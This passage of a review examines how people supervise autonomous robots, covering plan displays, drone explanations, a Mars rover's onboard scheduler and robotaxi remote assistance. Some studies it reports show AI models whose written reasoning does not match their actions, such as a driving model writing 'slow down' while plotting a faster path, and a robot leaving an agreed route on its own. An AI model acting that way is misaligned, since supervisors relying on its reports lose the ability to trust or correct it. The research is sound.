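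In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection*, the same team defines transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision making. ABOD3 fits this definition closely because it gets its information from the program that chooses the robot's actions. A display that inferred the plan from the robot's movements could highlight the wrong drive.

### What R5's observers understood

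In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot R5 online. About half also saw the ABOD3 display beside the robot. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large ABOD3 screen was on for some visitors and off for others. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know each person's group scored the answers.

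| Result | Video, robot only | Video with ABOD3 | In person, robot only | In person with ABOD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display raised accuracy significantly in both experiments (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). The paper gives the maximum score as six in each case, but the second experiment counted an extra question, which should have raised the maximum to eight. This does not affect the comparison between people with and without the display, but the scores from the two experiments are not on the same scale.

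People were poor judges of whether they understood the robot. Of those whose video showed only the robot, 68% said they understood its objective, yet the group earned less than a third of the available points. Some observers with science or engineering degrees thought R5 was mapping the room, looking for certain colours or about to throw something into a bucket.

ABOD3 did not prevent all such mistakes. It highlighted Sleep each time R5 shut down, but only one person in the online group with the display gave sleep as the reason the robot stopped. This was partly because the question was ambiguous. R5 also stops briefly to scan, and most people seem to have thought of those stops.

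The accuracy scores may also overstate how much people learned about the plan, because an observer who read "Detect Human" on the screen already had most of the answer when asked what the robot was for. Clear labels would help a real supervisor too, but a harder test would be to ask observers what R5 would do next if it jammed while checking for a person. To answer, they would need to know which drive had priority.

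The experiments measured observers' understanding but not their trust, and observers had no way to redirect the robot. The display did not make R5 seem more intelligent, although more people in the online group with ABOD3 thought that the robot was "thinking". Wortham and colleagues suggest that these observers were surprised by how many steps the robot needed just to get around.

Speech can help a supervisor who may not be able to look at a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say each behaviour aloud when selecting it, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display had. However, several robots speaking at once would be hard to follow.

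### When a robot leaves the agreed route

Unlike R5's observers, supervisors usually know a robot's earlier plan, and they may lose trust in the robot if it departs from that plan, even for a good reason. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested this with 82 people, mostly university students, who followed a four-legged robot through a simulated military mission. They had to reach a drop zone before a supply helicopter arrived and count suspicious barrels on the way.

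Participants first saw the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge. The researchers told them to follow the route strictly because a helicopter pilot was relying on it. The robot kept to the route in a training mission, but in the main mission it left it early to cross a dried-up riverbed that participants could not yet see.

For half the participants, the robot gave spoken updates throughout and announced that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the others, it turned without saying anything. Half of each group then learned that they had arrived two minutes early. The other half learned that the riverbed had not dried completely, quicksand blocked the way and the mission had failed.

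Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale four times during the main mission. Trust stayed stable when the robot explained its turn and dropped when it did not. The gap between the groups was 1.2 points just after the turn, 1.0 point before the outcome and 0.8 points after it.

The outcome mattered at least as much. At the end, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. An explanation did not soften the effect of failure, although Kox and colleagues had expected it to. People ended up trusting a silent robot that succeeded about as much as one that gave its reason and failed.

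Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the outcome effect. People who would later succeed already rated the robot's goodwill higher before it left the route, when they could not have known the result.

The explanation did not raise workload or reduce the accuracy of the barrel counts. The comparison robot was silent, so people might have trusted the other one more just because it spoke. Kox and colleagues doubt this because the spoken updates made no difference in training, when everything went to plan. Their argument is reasonable, but a robot that turned and said something irrelevant would have been a better comparison.

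The explanation preserved trust in a bad plan as well as in a good one, which is the most worrying result for a supervisor. The message was the same whether or not the riverbed was passable, and trust before the outcome did not differ significantly between the two cases. To decide whether to allow the detour, a supervisor would need to know how the robot had detected the dry river, whether the ground could bear its weight, and how long the team could wait before turning back to the bridge. The message included none of this information and did not mention the helicopter pilot.

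Participants had to stay close to the robot and could not overrule it, so the study does not show whether the explanation would have helped them intervene better or discouraged them from stopping the robot when they should have. Kox and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask permission before it leaves a plan, which is management by consent, or that people should agree in advance on the conditions under which it may do so. Such an agreement resembles a lost-link plan, and depends just as much on everyone knowing what was agreed.

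### Explanations from several drones at once

A supervisor can follow a single spoken sentence with little effort, but a group of drones may produce several explanations at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang had 26 students review the first version of their explanations for the DroneResponse search system. When several events happened together, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then redesigned the display.

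| Change | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Group related information | One box with the event and the camera pictures that led to the drone's decision |
| Give details only when the drone is unsure | The full box for low-confidence decisions, and only a coloured border round the drone's entry for others |
| Pair each event with its action | A short label beside the drone on the map, such as mist detected and flying lower |
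| Make requests for help stand out | A blinking controller icon and a message that the drone needs manual control |

The researchers tested the new version with five videos of recorded missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight online workers watched one video each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers stopped each video after a drone had explained an action and asked the viewers what was going on.

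When one drone responded correctly to mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. Two events at once were harder to follow. With brief explanations, 64% of the online workers understood both drones' actions, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. If the workers were spread evenly over the videos, about 16 people saw each one, so the difference is two or three people. Only a quarter of those who saw the detailed explanations noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking, although the explanation included the change.

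Brief explanations did not make the work feel easier. The median workload score was 86 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones. It was 66 and 72.5 in the two videos with a single event. Participants most often complained that things happened too fast, which shorter text can only partly solve.

People who understood what a drone was doing could also miss that it was wrong. When a drone in one video mistook an object for a person, 87.5% of the online workers knew that it had started tracking. But they correctly answered only 23% of the questions about what was really happening, compared with 62.5% for the video with real mist. Five of the seven experts also accepted that there was a person.

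Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment cannot establish this because every participant saw explanations. The camera picture may have been part of the problem. Ten of the 15 comments that objects in the video were hard to recognise came from participants who had watched the drone track the wrong object.

Giving details only for uncertain decisions is also risky, because a drone can be confident and wrong. In the two-event video with brief explanations, one drone confidently reported mist that was not there, so supervisors saw the short version of a false report. The students in the Recommender experiment were also more likely to accept wrong advice when the software was confident. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by possible harm as well as uncertainty, so supervisors would get a full explanation when a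 drone was about to abandon its search, even if its confidence were high.

Supervisors also need time to check the evidence. When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the online workers looked at the camera picture or wanted to. When two drones reported events, only about 20% said they looked at both pictures. Putting the picture next to the explanation means supervisors don't have to search the screen for it, but they still need time to look at it.

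The study came closest to measuring intervention in a video where a drone could not carry out its return command and asked for manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed the fault and said they would have taken over. They were watching a recording, so it is unknown how many would have taken over in time or landed the drone safely.

### Stopping a rescue robot to change its tasks

*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface from the Technical University of Darmstadt for rescue and inspection robots. When a robot works by itself, the supervisor can see its planned path and a list of its tasks, with the current one highlighted. A progress bar appears when a task starts, then turns green if the task succeeds or red if it fails.

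The supervisor can pause the mission, stop it, skip the current task or go back to the previous one. The robot can also ask for help, for instance in confirming that it has found a victim. But to change the mission itself, or to make the robot do something its current behaviour does not support, the supervisor has to halt it.

Suppose the list tells the robot to inspect the pump room, the corridor and the store in that order. If the corridor is full of smoke, the supervisor can skip it. If a worker reports that someone is trapped in the boiler room, which is not on the list, the supervisor must halt the mission and then send the robot there with a separate command or drive it by hand, because skipping and going back only reach places on the list. Similarly, CCAST's commanders could start the phases of their mission plan but not rearrange them.

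Halting is a sensible fallback for a ground robot, which can usually stand still while the supervisor thinks, but it would suit a fixed-wing drone badly. The stop command also has to be reliable. Fabian and von Stryk warn that the on-screen emergency stop is sent over an ordinary network connection and may not arrive, so they advise using it only when its failure would not be dangerous. The robots' physical emergency stops work independently of it.

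Other features help keep the supervisor from acting on wrong beliefs about the robot. Each camera view shows its delay and frame rate, which would have helped the CCAST commanders who were working with data half a minute old. The colour of the whole interface changes with the robot's operating mode. Operators had repeatedly tried to move the robot's arm with the gamepad while it was set to drive the robot, causing a few minor collisions, so Fabian and von Stryk gave arm control its own mode and colour. The Nogales pilot's lever posed the same kind of problem on a larger scale, because its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft.

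The evidence for Hector UI comes from competitions. Its team won an inspection challenge in France in 2017 and another in Japan in 2018, and has used the interface in rescue contests since 2017. These results show that skilled operators can work with it under pressure, but not how much the interface contributed to the team's success. Nobody compared it with another interface or measured how well operators understood the robot's plan.

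### Plans written by language models

Programmers wrote R5's drives and Hector's task lists, so their software has a plan ready to display. A newer kind of robot is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. The model learns from recorded demonstrations instead of following a task list, and its internal calculations have no labelled parts for a display to highlight.

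Some of these models write their steps in ordinary language before they move. Researchers call this embodied chain-of-thought, after the step-by-step text that language models produce before answering a question. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in September 2025, also writes its steps before acting.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes out its plan before it moves the robot's arm. The text gives the whole plan, the steps already done and the step to do next. If the instruction is to put the soup and the butter in a basket, the model might write that it now needs to pick up the soup. It then produces a series of small arm movements. When it reaches the end of the step, it updates the text.

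The model chooses its movements based on this text, the camera image and the original instruction. A supervisor who sees the plan can therefore try to correct it in words. If the model has written "pick up the soup" but the soup tin is leaking, the supervisor could change the line to "pick up the butter" and let the model continue. Wu and colleagues say that an outside agent can easily correct such a plan, citing a 2024 paper by Zawalski and colleagues on embodied chain-of-thought.

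Correcting a robot by editing its written steps is appealing because the supervisor needs no map, slider or list of plays. However, the correction works only if the written steps control the robot's movements. The model still receives the original instruction and the camera's view of the soup, and either may influence the movements more than the edited line does. The supervisor also has less time to check the plan than with the Mars drive planned by a language model, because a robot arm may start to move as soon as the model has written a step.

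### Do the movements follow the words?

In one of Wu and colleagues' simulated examples, the model wrote that it should pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese instead. On a set of tasks it had trained on, its written plans were always correct and most failures happened because its movements did not follow them, so a supervisor could not have detected those failures by reading the plans.

Wu and colleagues tried to close this gap with a check before each step. The model proposes ten series of movements. The software simulates each one, and a second model compares the final picture with the written step. The robot carries out the first series that passes. The check raised the success rate most when conditions were unfamiliar. With a new camera angle and background, the robot completed 45% of its tasks, over 17 percentage points more than with any other method tested.

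This check gives the written plan some control over the robot's movements, because the robot tries to reject those that do not match it. In principle, the check would also apply to a line that a supervisor had edited, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. The robot still fails if all ten proposals are bad or if the second model interprets the picture incorrectly. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, where the software could predict the result of each movement with an exact copy of the robot's world. A robot in a real kitchen would have to rely on less accurate predictions.

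A match between words and movements still does not prove that the words caused the movements. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which the researchers cut off the text after a certain number of steps, forced the model to act at once, and measured how far this action was from the one it chose after writing everything. A large distance suggests that the missing text affected the action. For example, if the full text leads to a movement of 4 cm right and 2 cm down, and the shortened text leads to 3 cm right and 2 cm down, the distance is 1 cm.

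The distance was notably small when the model wrote nothing, which suggests that it could choose a similar action without the text. *Fast ECoT* attributes this to the model having been built from an earlier one that had learned to act without writing. A large distance does not prove that the model was using the reasons in the missing text, because cutting off the text may itself confuse the model.

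The same work tested a faster version that keeps writing text while the robot moves. The text generally had less influence on the robot's actions in this version, probably because it described a moment that had already passed. A supervisor reading it would get outdated information, as with delayed video.

### A car that writes "slow down" and speeds up

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gaps in driving models. These models describe the scene, give a reason for a manoeuvre, name the manoeuvre and then plot a path. Foutter and colleagues distinguish whether the text improves the driving from whether it reflects how the model chose its path, since it could do the first without the second.

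An initial comparison on 200 scenes used two versions of an existing driving model, one of which had received further training to improve its paths. That version often produced better paths even where a human judge found its written reasoning no better, or worse. The training had apparently improved the model's driving without improving its written reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to detect five kinds of mismatch, such as a description that does not fit the picture or a reason that does not fit the path. They used its output to train a driving model and compared the result with other methods on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

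| Training method | Reason fits the path | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths only | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Also rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Also rewarded by Pinocchio | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's training made the text more consistent with the path, but its path error was about 4% larger than that of the model trained only for accuracy. The stated reason still did not fit the path in nearly three out of ten cases. The consistency scores may also be too high, because Google's Gemini model both labeled which training examples were consistent and judged the final results. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with most human judges 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the kind of mismatch.

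The gaps were much wider in emergencies. The researchers used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. In one scene, the model trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but plotted a path that sped up. Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio plotted a path that braked.

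That model did best overall, but it seldom passed the full test. According to Gemini's verdicts, its path responded properly to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes and its text did so in 12. Both responded, with the text giving the hazard as the reason for the manoeuvre, in only five scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 managed this in about three, so the reported improvement of 1.6 times is a difference of about two scenes. Because the model's path responded properly in nine more scenes than its text, there were at least nine in which the path avoided danger but the text gave no proper warning of it. A supervisor who relied on the text would have missed those hazards, and might have overruled a car that was right to brake.

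The models plotted paths for recorded scenes and did not drive cars, so the study does not show whether a model would have corrected itself a second later. The researchers also did not ask people to supervise the models, so there are no results on whether the text helps a person understand them, trust them appropriately or step in at the right moment.

### Testing whether a correction works

Foutter and colleagues also show why consistency between the text and the path is not enough to establish that the text determines the path. The two will always agree if it does, but they can also agree when the model has chosen its path by some other means and produced a reason that fits. Telling these cases apart requires changing the text and seeing whether the path changes too. If a person replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, even though the picture is the same. Foutter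 and colleagues describe this test but judge it impractical as a direct training goal, and measure consistency instead.

R5's display, ABOD3, avoids the problem because it highlights the drive that the planner is running. The planner acts on the tree itself, so if someone moved Emergency Avoid above Detect Human, the robot would back away from a nearby wall before it checked for a person. An observer might still think a person was present when there was only a dog, because R5 recognises people by their heat. The robot would flash its lights at the dog, and ABOD3 would correctly highlight Detect Human.

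A supervisor can correct a robot by editing its written plan only if the edit changes what the robot does, which Foutter and colleagues did not test. Testing this requires running trials both with and without the edit. Suppose a robot faces a soup tin and a packet of butter, and in every trial it writes that it will pick up the soup. In 100 trials, the tester changes "soup" to "butter", and the robot picks up the butter in 70 of them. If it also picks up the butter in 60 of 100 trials without the change, the edit made a difference in only about 10 trials out of 100, and the supervisor needs another way to stop the arm.

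## Supervising the Perseverance rover's planner on Mars

The team that operates Perseverance, the car-sized rover that NASA landed on Mars in February 2021, cannot switch it off immediately, as a person standing next to a robot arm could. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, gives the one-way signal time as roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the two planets are. At the average distance of 225 million km, it is about 12.5 minutes, so a warning from the rover and the team's reply would together take about 25 minutes. A 30-second veto window like the one in the MAUVE simulator would close before the warning reached Earth.

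The rover also has few chances to communicate. The team must therefore send instructions for one or more Martian days, called sols, at a time (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*). If an activity fails soon after a contact ends, the team may not find out until the next contact.

The team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore cannot approve or veto each plan revision. It approves limits in advance, and the rover's planner revises the schedule within them. The team learns from telemetry which schedule the rover carried out. The Predator B's lost-link plan also had to work without contact, but the aircraft could not revise its stored route by itself.

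### The cost of fixed start times

Earlier rovers, and Perseverance for its first two and a half years, started each activity at a time that planners on Earth had set. Planners allowed extra time because an activity that ran long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. They kept such cancellations to fewer than one in 100 plans, but when activities finished early, the rover stayed awake, using energy, until the next start time. Gaines and colleagues cite a study of the older Curiosity rover in which blocks of commands finished more than 20% early on average.

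*Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the old method in which some science observations start at 11:54 and a drive starts at 13:12. The observations should take 53 minutes, so the rover would probably be ready to drive at about 12:47 but would wait another 25 minutes.

The new method replaces the fixed times with a plan file that states what each activity needs.

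| Activity | Limits in the plan file |
|---|---|
| Science observations | Run between 11:30 and 13:30; expected to take 53 minutes; need a warm mast and cameras |
| Drive | Starts after the observations; needs warm drive motors; cannot overlap a radio pass |
| Pictures after the drive | Start after the drive; cannot overlap the science observations |

Each activity also has a priority, an expected power use, and a cutoff time at which the rover must stop it. The team sets a minimum battery charge for the whole plan, and another for when the next plan takes over. Scientists who need an observation at an exact time can shrink its window to a single moment, so the planner cannot move it.

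### How the rover builds a schedule

Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, describes software that has to share a 133 MHz processor with about 90 other tasks. It saves computing time by placing activities one at a time, in order of priority:

1. It takes the next activity and lists the start times that its window allows.
2. It removes start times that would break a dependency, draw too much power or need equipment that is already in use.
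3. It adds heating. Motors and instruments must be warm before they run, and warming them takes longer in the cold of the morning. Two activities that use the same heated part can share the heating.
4. It adds the periods when the rover must be awake, and checks that the battery will stay above its limits. Being awake drains the battery faster than the rover's generator can charge it, so the rover naps between activities.
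5. If everything fits, it fixes the activity in the schedule and moves on to the next. It never goes back to move or delete an activity it has already placed.

Because of the last step, the planner can miss a better schedule. Suppose two one-hour observations both need the mast. The more important one can run at any time from 12:00 to 15:00, and the other only from 12:00 to 13:00. If the planner puts the more important one at 12:00, the other no longer fits, although both would have fitted in the opposite order. The team can prevent this by changing the start of the more important observation's window to 13:00.

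To make that correction, operators have to know how the planner behaves. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, say experienced operators expected the rover to make clever choices about saving energy. The designers instead trained them to expect that nine times out of ten an activity would start as early as its window allowed, even if that wasted energy. A planner that follows such a simple rule is less efficient than an ideal one, but people on Earth can predict what the rover will do.

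### What makes the rover reschedule

Another program checks the schedule about once a second and handles small deviations without rebuilding it. If the rover is idle, the program can start the next activity early. If an activity isn't ready, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the program delays it, and cancels it if the delay becomes too long. The engineers call this automatic cancellation a veto.

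Larger deviations make the planner build a new schedule. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the triggers:

- a new plan starts, or the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the software stops or drops it
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount
- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

The planner took an average of six seconds to build a schedule in the first year. By 25 September 2025 it had built 10,688 schedules over 656 sols, or about 16 per sol. People on Earth could not have reviewed each revision before it took effect.

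### A drive that ends half an hour early

In a hypothetical plan, the rover starts a drive at 12:00 with its battery at 80%. The drive should take two hours and use 12 percentage points of charge an hour. Taking pictures afterwards takes 30 minutes and uses 4 points. Filming dust devils, which are small whirlwinds, is optional. It takes 20 minutes and uses 3 points, and the rover can do it at any time between 13:00 and 15:00 when it is not driving or taking pictures. The battery must not fall below 50%.

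| Activity | Schedule at 12:00 | Battery afterwards | Schedule after the drive ends early | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 12:00 to 14:00 | 56% | 12:00 to 13:30 | 62% |
| Pictures | 14:00 to 14:30 | 52% | 13:30 to 14:00 | 58% |
| Dust-devil film | Left out; it would take the battery to 49% | – | 14:00 to 14:20 | 55% |
| Sleep | From 14:30 | – | From 14:20 | – |

The early finish saves 6 points of charge. When the drive ends at 13:30, the planner builds a new schedule. It places the pictures first because they are mandatory, and the film now fits too. The rover does more work than the first schedule included, yet goes to sleep ten minutes earlier with more charge.

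The drive could also run long. If it lasted until 14:20, the battery would be at 52%, and taking the pictures would drain it below the 50% limit. A cutoff at 14:10 would leave 54%, enough to take the pictures and finish with exactly 50%.

By approving this plan, the team accepts that the drive may end at any time up to 14:10, that the pictures will start whenever it ends, and that the film may not happen. All the possible outcomes must be safe and useful, but the team does not need to choose among them.

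### Checking the plan before sending it

The team's first idea for checking a plan was to simulate many possible sols. In *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a plan many times with randomly varied conditions, such as activity durations. For the plan above, the film might happen in 700 of 1,000 runs, and the drive might reach its cutoff in 20. If 20 is too many, the team can shorten the drive or start it earlier. Chi and colleagues used the simulations to choose settings that would work under varied conditions.

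Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization*, designed a display that shows how much the possible schedules vary. Their preliminary results suggested that the display made operators more confident in the automated scheduler and more likely to adopt it. Confidence is a weak measure here, as it was with RoboLeader. A better test would be whether operators can predict which activities will run.

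According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the mission's engineers had planned to "simulate the multiverse" and remove bad outcomes before approving a plan. They now simulate the most likely conditions, send the plan, and deal with problems as they arise. They can do this because the team keeps the range of outcomes narrow. Most cameras work only in daylight, instruments that share the mast or arm restrict each other, and time windows and dependencies determine much of the order of activities. The team also does not let the planner choose between very different sols, such as one with a drive and one in which the rover drills a rock instead.

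Running a single simulation is a reasonable way to save time when the team has only a few hours to prepare each plan, but it could miss a rare combination of delays. The mission relies on other protections for such cases. The planner cannot change the times of radio passes, and its commands go through the same safety checks as commands from people. Separate monitors track the battery, temperatures and power use.

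Several ground tools help the team understand a plan before sending it.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| COCPIT | Lets the team enter activities, time windows and dependencies |
| Copilot | Builds a schedule on Earth with the same underlying method as the rover |
| Crosscheck | Shows the scheduling steps, explains why an activity did not fit, and suggests which limits to relax |
| SSim | Runs the plan file through a simulation made from the rover's own software, including rescheduling |

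In the example with two observations, Crosscheck could show that the second failed because the first was using the mast during the only hour when the second could run. Without that explanation, an operator might lower the second observation's energy use, which would not help.

The simulation can still be wrong about Mars, because SSim uses predicted temperatures and battery levels while the rover uses measurements. Even when Copilot and SSim produce the same schedule, both may have used the same bad temperature forecast.

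### Finding out what the rover did

Under the old method, the plan sent to the rover was a good enough record of what it had done and when. Now the rover's actual activities can differ considerably from that plan. The rover sends back a list of the activities it has completed and its forecast for the rest of the schedule. A tool called AutoRML then copies the original plan and changes the times to match, producing the "as-run" plan. Another tool, SP Dashboard, shows how the schedule changed through the sol. It can display both simulated and real data, so operators can compare what they expected with what happened.

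The as-run plan also provides the starting point for the next simulation, so the team needs it to make the next plan. If the rover skipped the film and slept early, its battery may be fuller than originally predicted, and the next plan can include more activities.

The tools do not show operators everything. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the mission still had three unreconciled power models. The onboard software also contains heating workarounds that reduce safety margins without showing this to the user, so the rover's behaviour sometimes seems physically impossible. Operators found these new kinds of failure harder to recognise and recover from than simple command errors, but tolerated them because the planner's benefits were large.

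The planner also tended to drop some activities unnecessarily. If an activity needs heating and its start time can vary by less than 15 minutes, a colder morning than predicted can delay it past the end of its window. COCPIT now adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier and forces the rover to wake up and begin heating. This uses extra energy, but operators don't have to remember a special rule.

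### From half an hour of control to daily use

Development of the planner began in 2016. JPL first let it control the rover in spring 2023, in a trial that lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. In the third and last trial, the planner ran real activities for a whole sol. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), it entered primary operations on 5 October 2023.

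Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, describes how the team gave the planner more freedom in two stages. At first, a schedule could only stretch or shrink, with its activities in a fixed order. In the second stage, the planner could reorder activities and add optional ones. More than 150 staff took part in training, which had over ten hours of material. For about six months, each shift also had a specialist who understood the planner and prepared the as-run plan.

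Some of the planner's features were never used. One would have let it replace an activity with a more demanding version if there was energy to spare. The software could do this, but the team judged that the benefit did not justify the testing and the extra work for operators.

### Gains in time, energy and distance

The planner's engineers have published several results.

| Measure | Reported result |
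|---|---|
| Driving distance | Nearly 800 metres more in the first year, and up to 75 metres more in one drive |
| Energy after two failed sampling attempts | About 1,000 watt-hours saved, nearly 40% of the battery's charge |
| Optional activities, over more than 300 sols to 2025 | 96% ran, adding about 7.7% to the other activities |
| Time to prepare a plan for one sol | Under 6 hours on average by March 2025, against a goal of 5 |

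Failed sampling attempts show most clearly how the planner saved time. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, explain that the planner shut the rover down after each failure instead of keeping it awake for the rest of the allotted time, so the team could try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

The extra 800 metres is only about 6% of the 13 km the rover drove under the planner up to late January 2025. The 7.7% figure comes from what Chien calls an informal analysis, which counts activities without weighing their scientific value. He considers the avoided recharging sols more valuable than the optional activities.

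The latest figure is higher. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported that a paper had found a gain of more than 10% in the rover's science productivity. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also credits the planner with reducing wasted time and energy. Perseverance could not run the same sol both with the planner and with fixed times, so any percentage depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done with fixed times.

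Some of the saved energy is also wasted. The energy forecasts made on Earth are still cautious, so the team may plan too little activity for the charge the rover actually has. When the battery is nearly full, the planner uses up the saved energy by keeping the rover awake to avoid overcharging. Optional activities help because the team can include them even when it forecasts no energy for them.

Better timing can also improve the science. The rover once filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, when conditions were better. The benefit varies by instrument. Gaines reports better data from SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, because the planner heats it more efficiently. Waldram warns that SHERLOC has a narrow safe temperature range and allows little flexibility in its heating.

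The mission filed 159 incident reports between the rollout and March 2025, of which 25 were connected with the new system. Six of these involved failed activities, and more than half of those six came from faulty heating data. The team never went back to fixed times because of an incident, although it did so for software updates and when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. This is strong evidence that the planner works in daily use, but weaker evidence about supervision, because the reported measures cover the rover's output and shift length, not how well operators predicted the schedule or how many bad plans they caught.

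### Two drives with waypoints from a language model

The onboard planner schedules drives, but human drivers on Earth normally set the route by marking waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, a generative AI model proposed the waypoints instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres in two and a half hours on the second.

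The model was Anthropic's Claude. It worked from orbital images and a slope map, on which it identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language the rover's drivers use.

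The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments than the model had.

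JPL's and Anthropic's accounts do not quite match. JPL says the model used the same images and data as human planners and created the route without their input. But in Anthropic's account of the ripples, the drivers changed the route using images the model lacked. The demonstration is therefore better described as management by consent, in which the model proposed a route and people, with hours to decide, corrected and approved it.

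Both drives succeeded, but the waypoints were only one reason. Perseverance's AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints, so it may have avoided some hazards that the model missed. Nobody reported comparing the model's routes with ones that human drivers had drawn for the same ground, and two drives are too few to show how often the model would propose a dangerous route. The model also chose the waypoints on Earth before the drives began, so the drives didn't test whether it could revise a route on Mars.

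Anthropic says the engineers estimate that the method will halve the time needed to plan a route. A fair measurement would include the time spent preparing the model's data and checking its work. Checking is the most important step to keep. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in soft soil and never drove again. A simulation can miss such a hazard if the terrain data do not show how soft the ground is, and then only a driver who looks closely at the pictures is likely to object. JPL could test whether shorter reviews miss more hazards by planting unsafe waypoints in some practice routes and counting how many the drivers find, first with the usual review time and then with half of it.

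## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

A worker who helps a robotaxi usually has seconds to respond, while the engineers who checked Perseverance's route had hours to find a bad waypoint. The worker may also not have seen the car before it asks for help. The industry calls this work remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares it to a dispatcher advising human truck drivers. Aurora runs driverless trucks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published more about how its remote assistance works and about the evening in December 2025 when it broke down.

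### From a doubtful lane to an answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. With details from Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey of February 2026, the exchange goes like this:

1. The software is unsure which lane the cones close, so it sends a question.
2. The question goes to a free worker who has passed a test for that kind of request.
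3. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The worker answers, for instance that the cones close the left lane.
5. The car weighs the answer against its current readings and decides what to do.
6. The worker returns to a pool, and the next question may come from any car.

The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for remote staff to reply. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of questions before anyone replies, and that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed.

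Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. For harder ones, the worker can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a certain lane, or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested that a car on a blocked, narrow street use a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a truck through. The car can refuse or delay following a suggestion. In another example, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

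In management by consent, the automation proposes an action and a person approves it. A robotaxi follows this arrangement when it stops at an unlit traffic signal and waits for confirmation from remote staff. The roles are reversed when staff suggest a path and the automation accepts it.

### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers and brakes the car, so delay is dangerous. The median one-way delay between Waymo's cars and its staff in the Philippines is 250 milliseconds. With that delay each way, a car going 30 miles an hour would travel nearly 7 metres while its video reached a remote driver and a command came back, even if the driver reacted instantly.

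Remote assistance tolerates delay better than remote driving because the car does its own braking and steering. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the service does not rely on remote drivers. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 staff had used it only in training. Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies.

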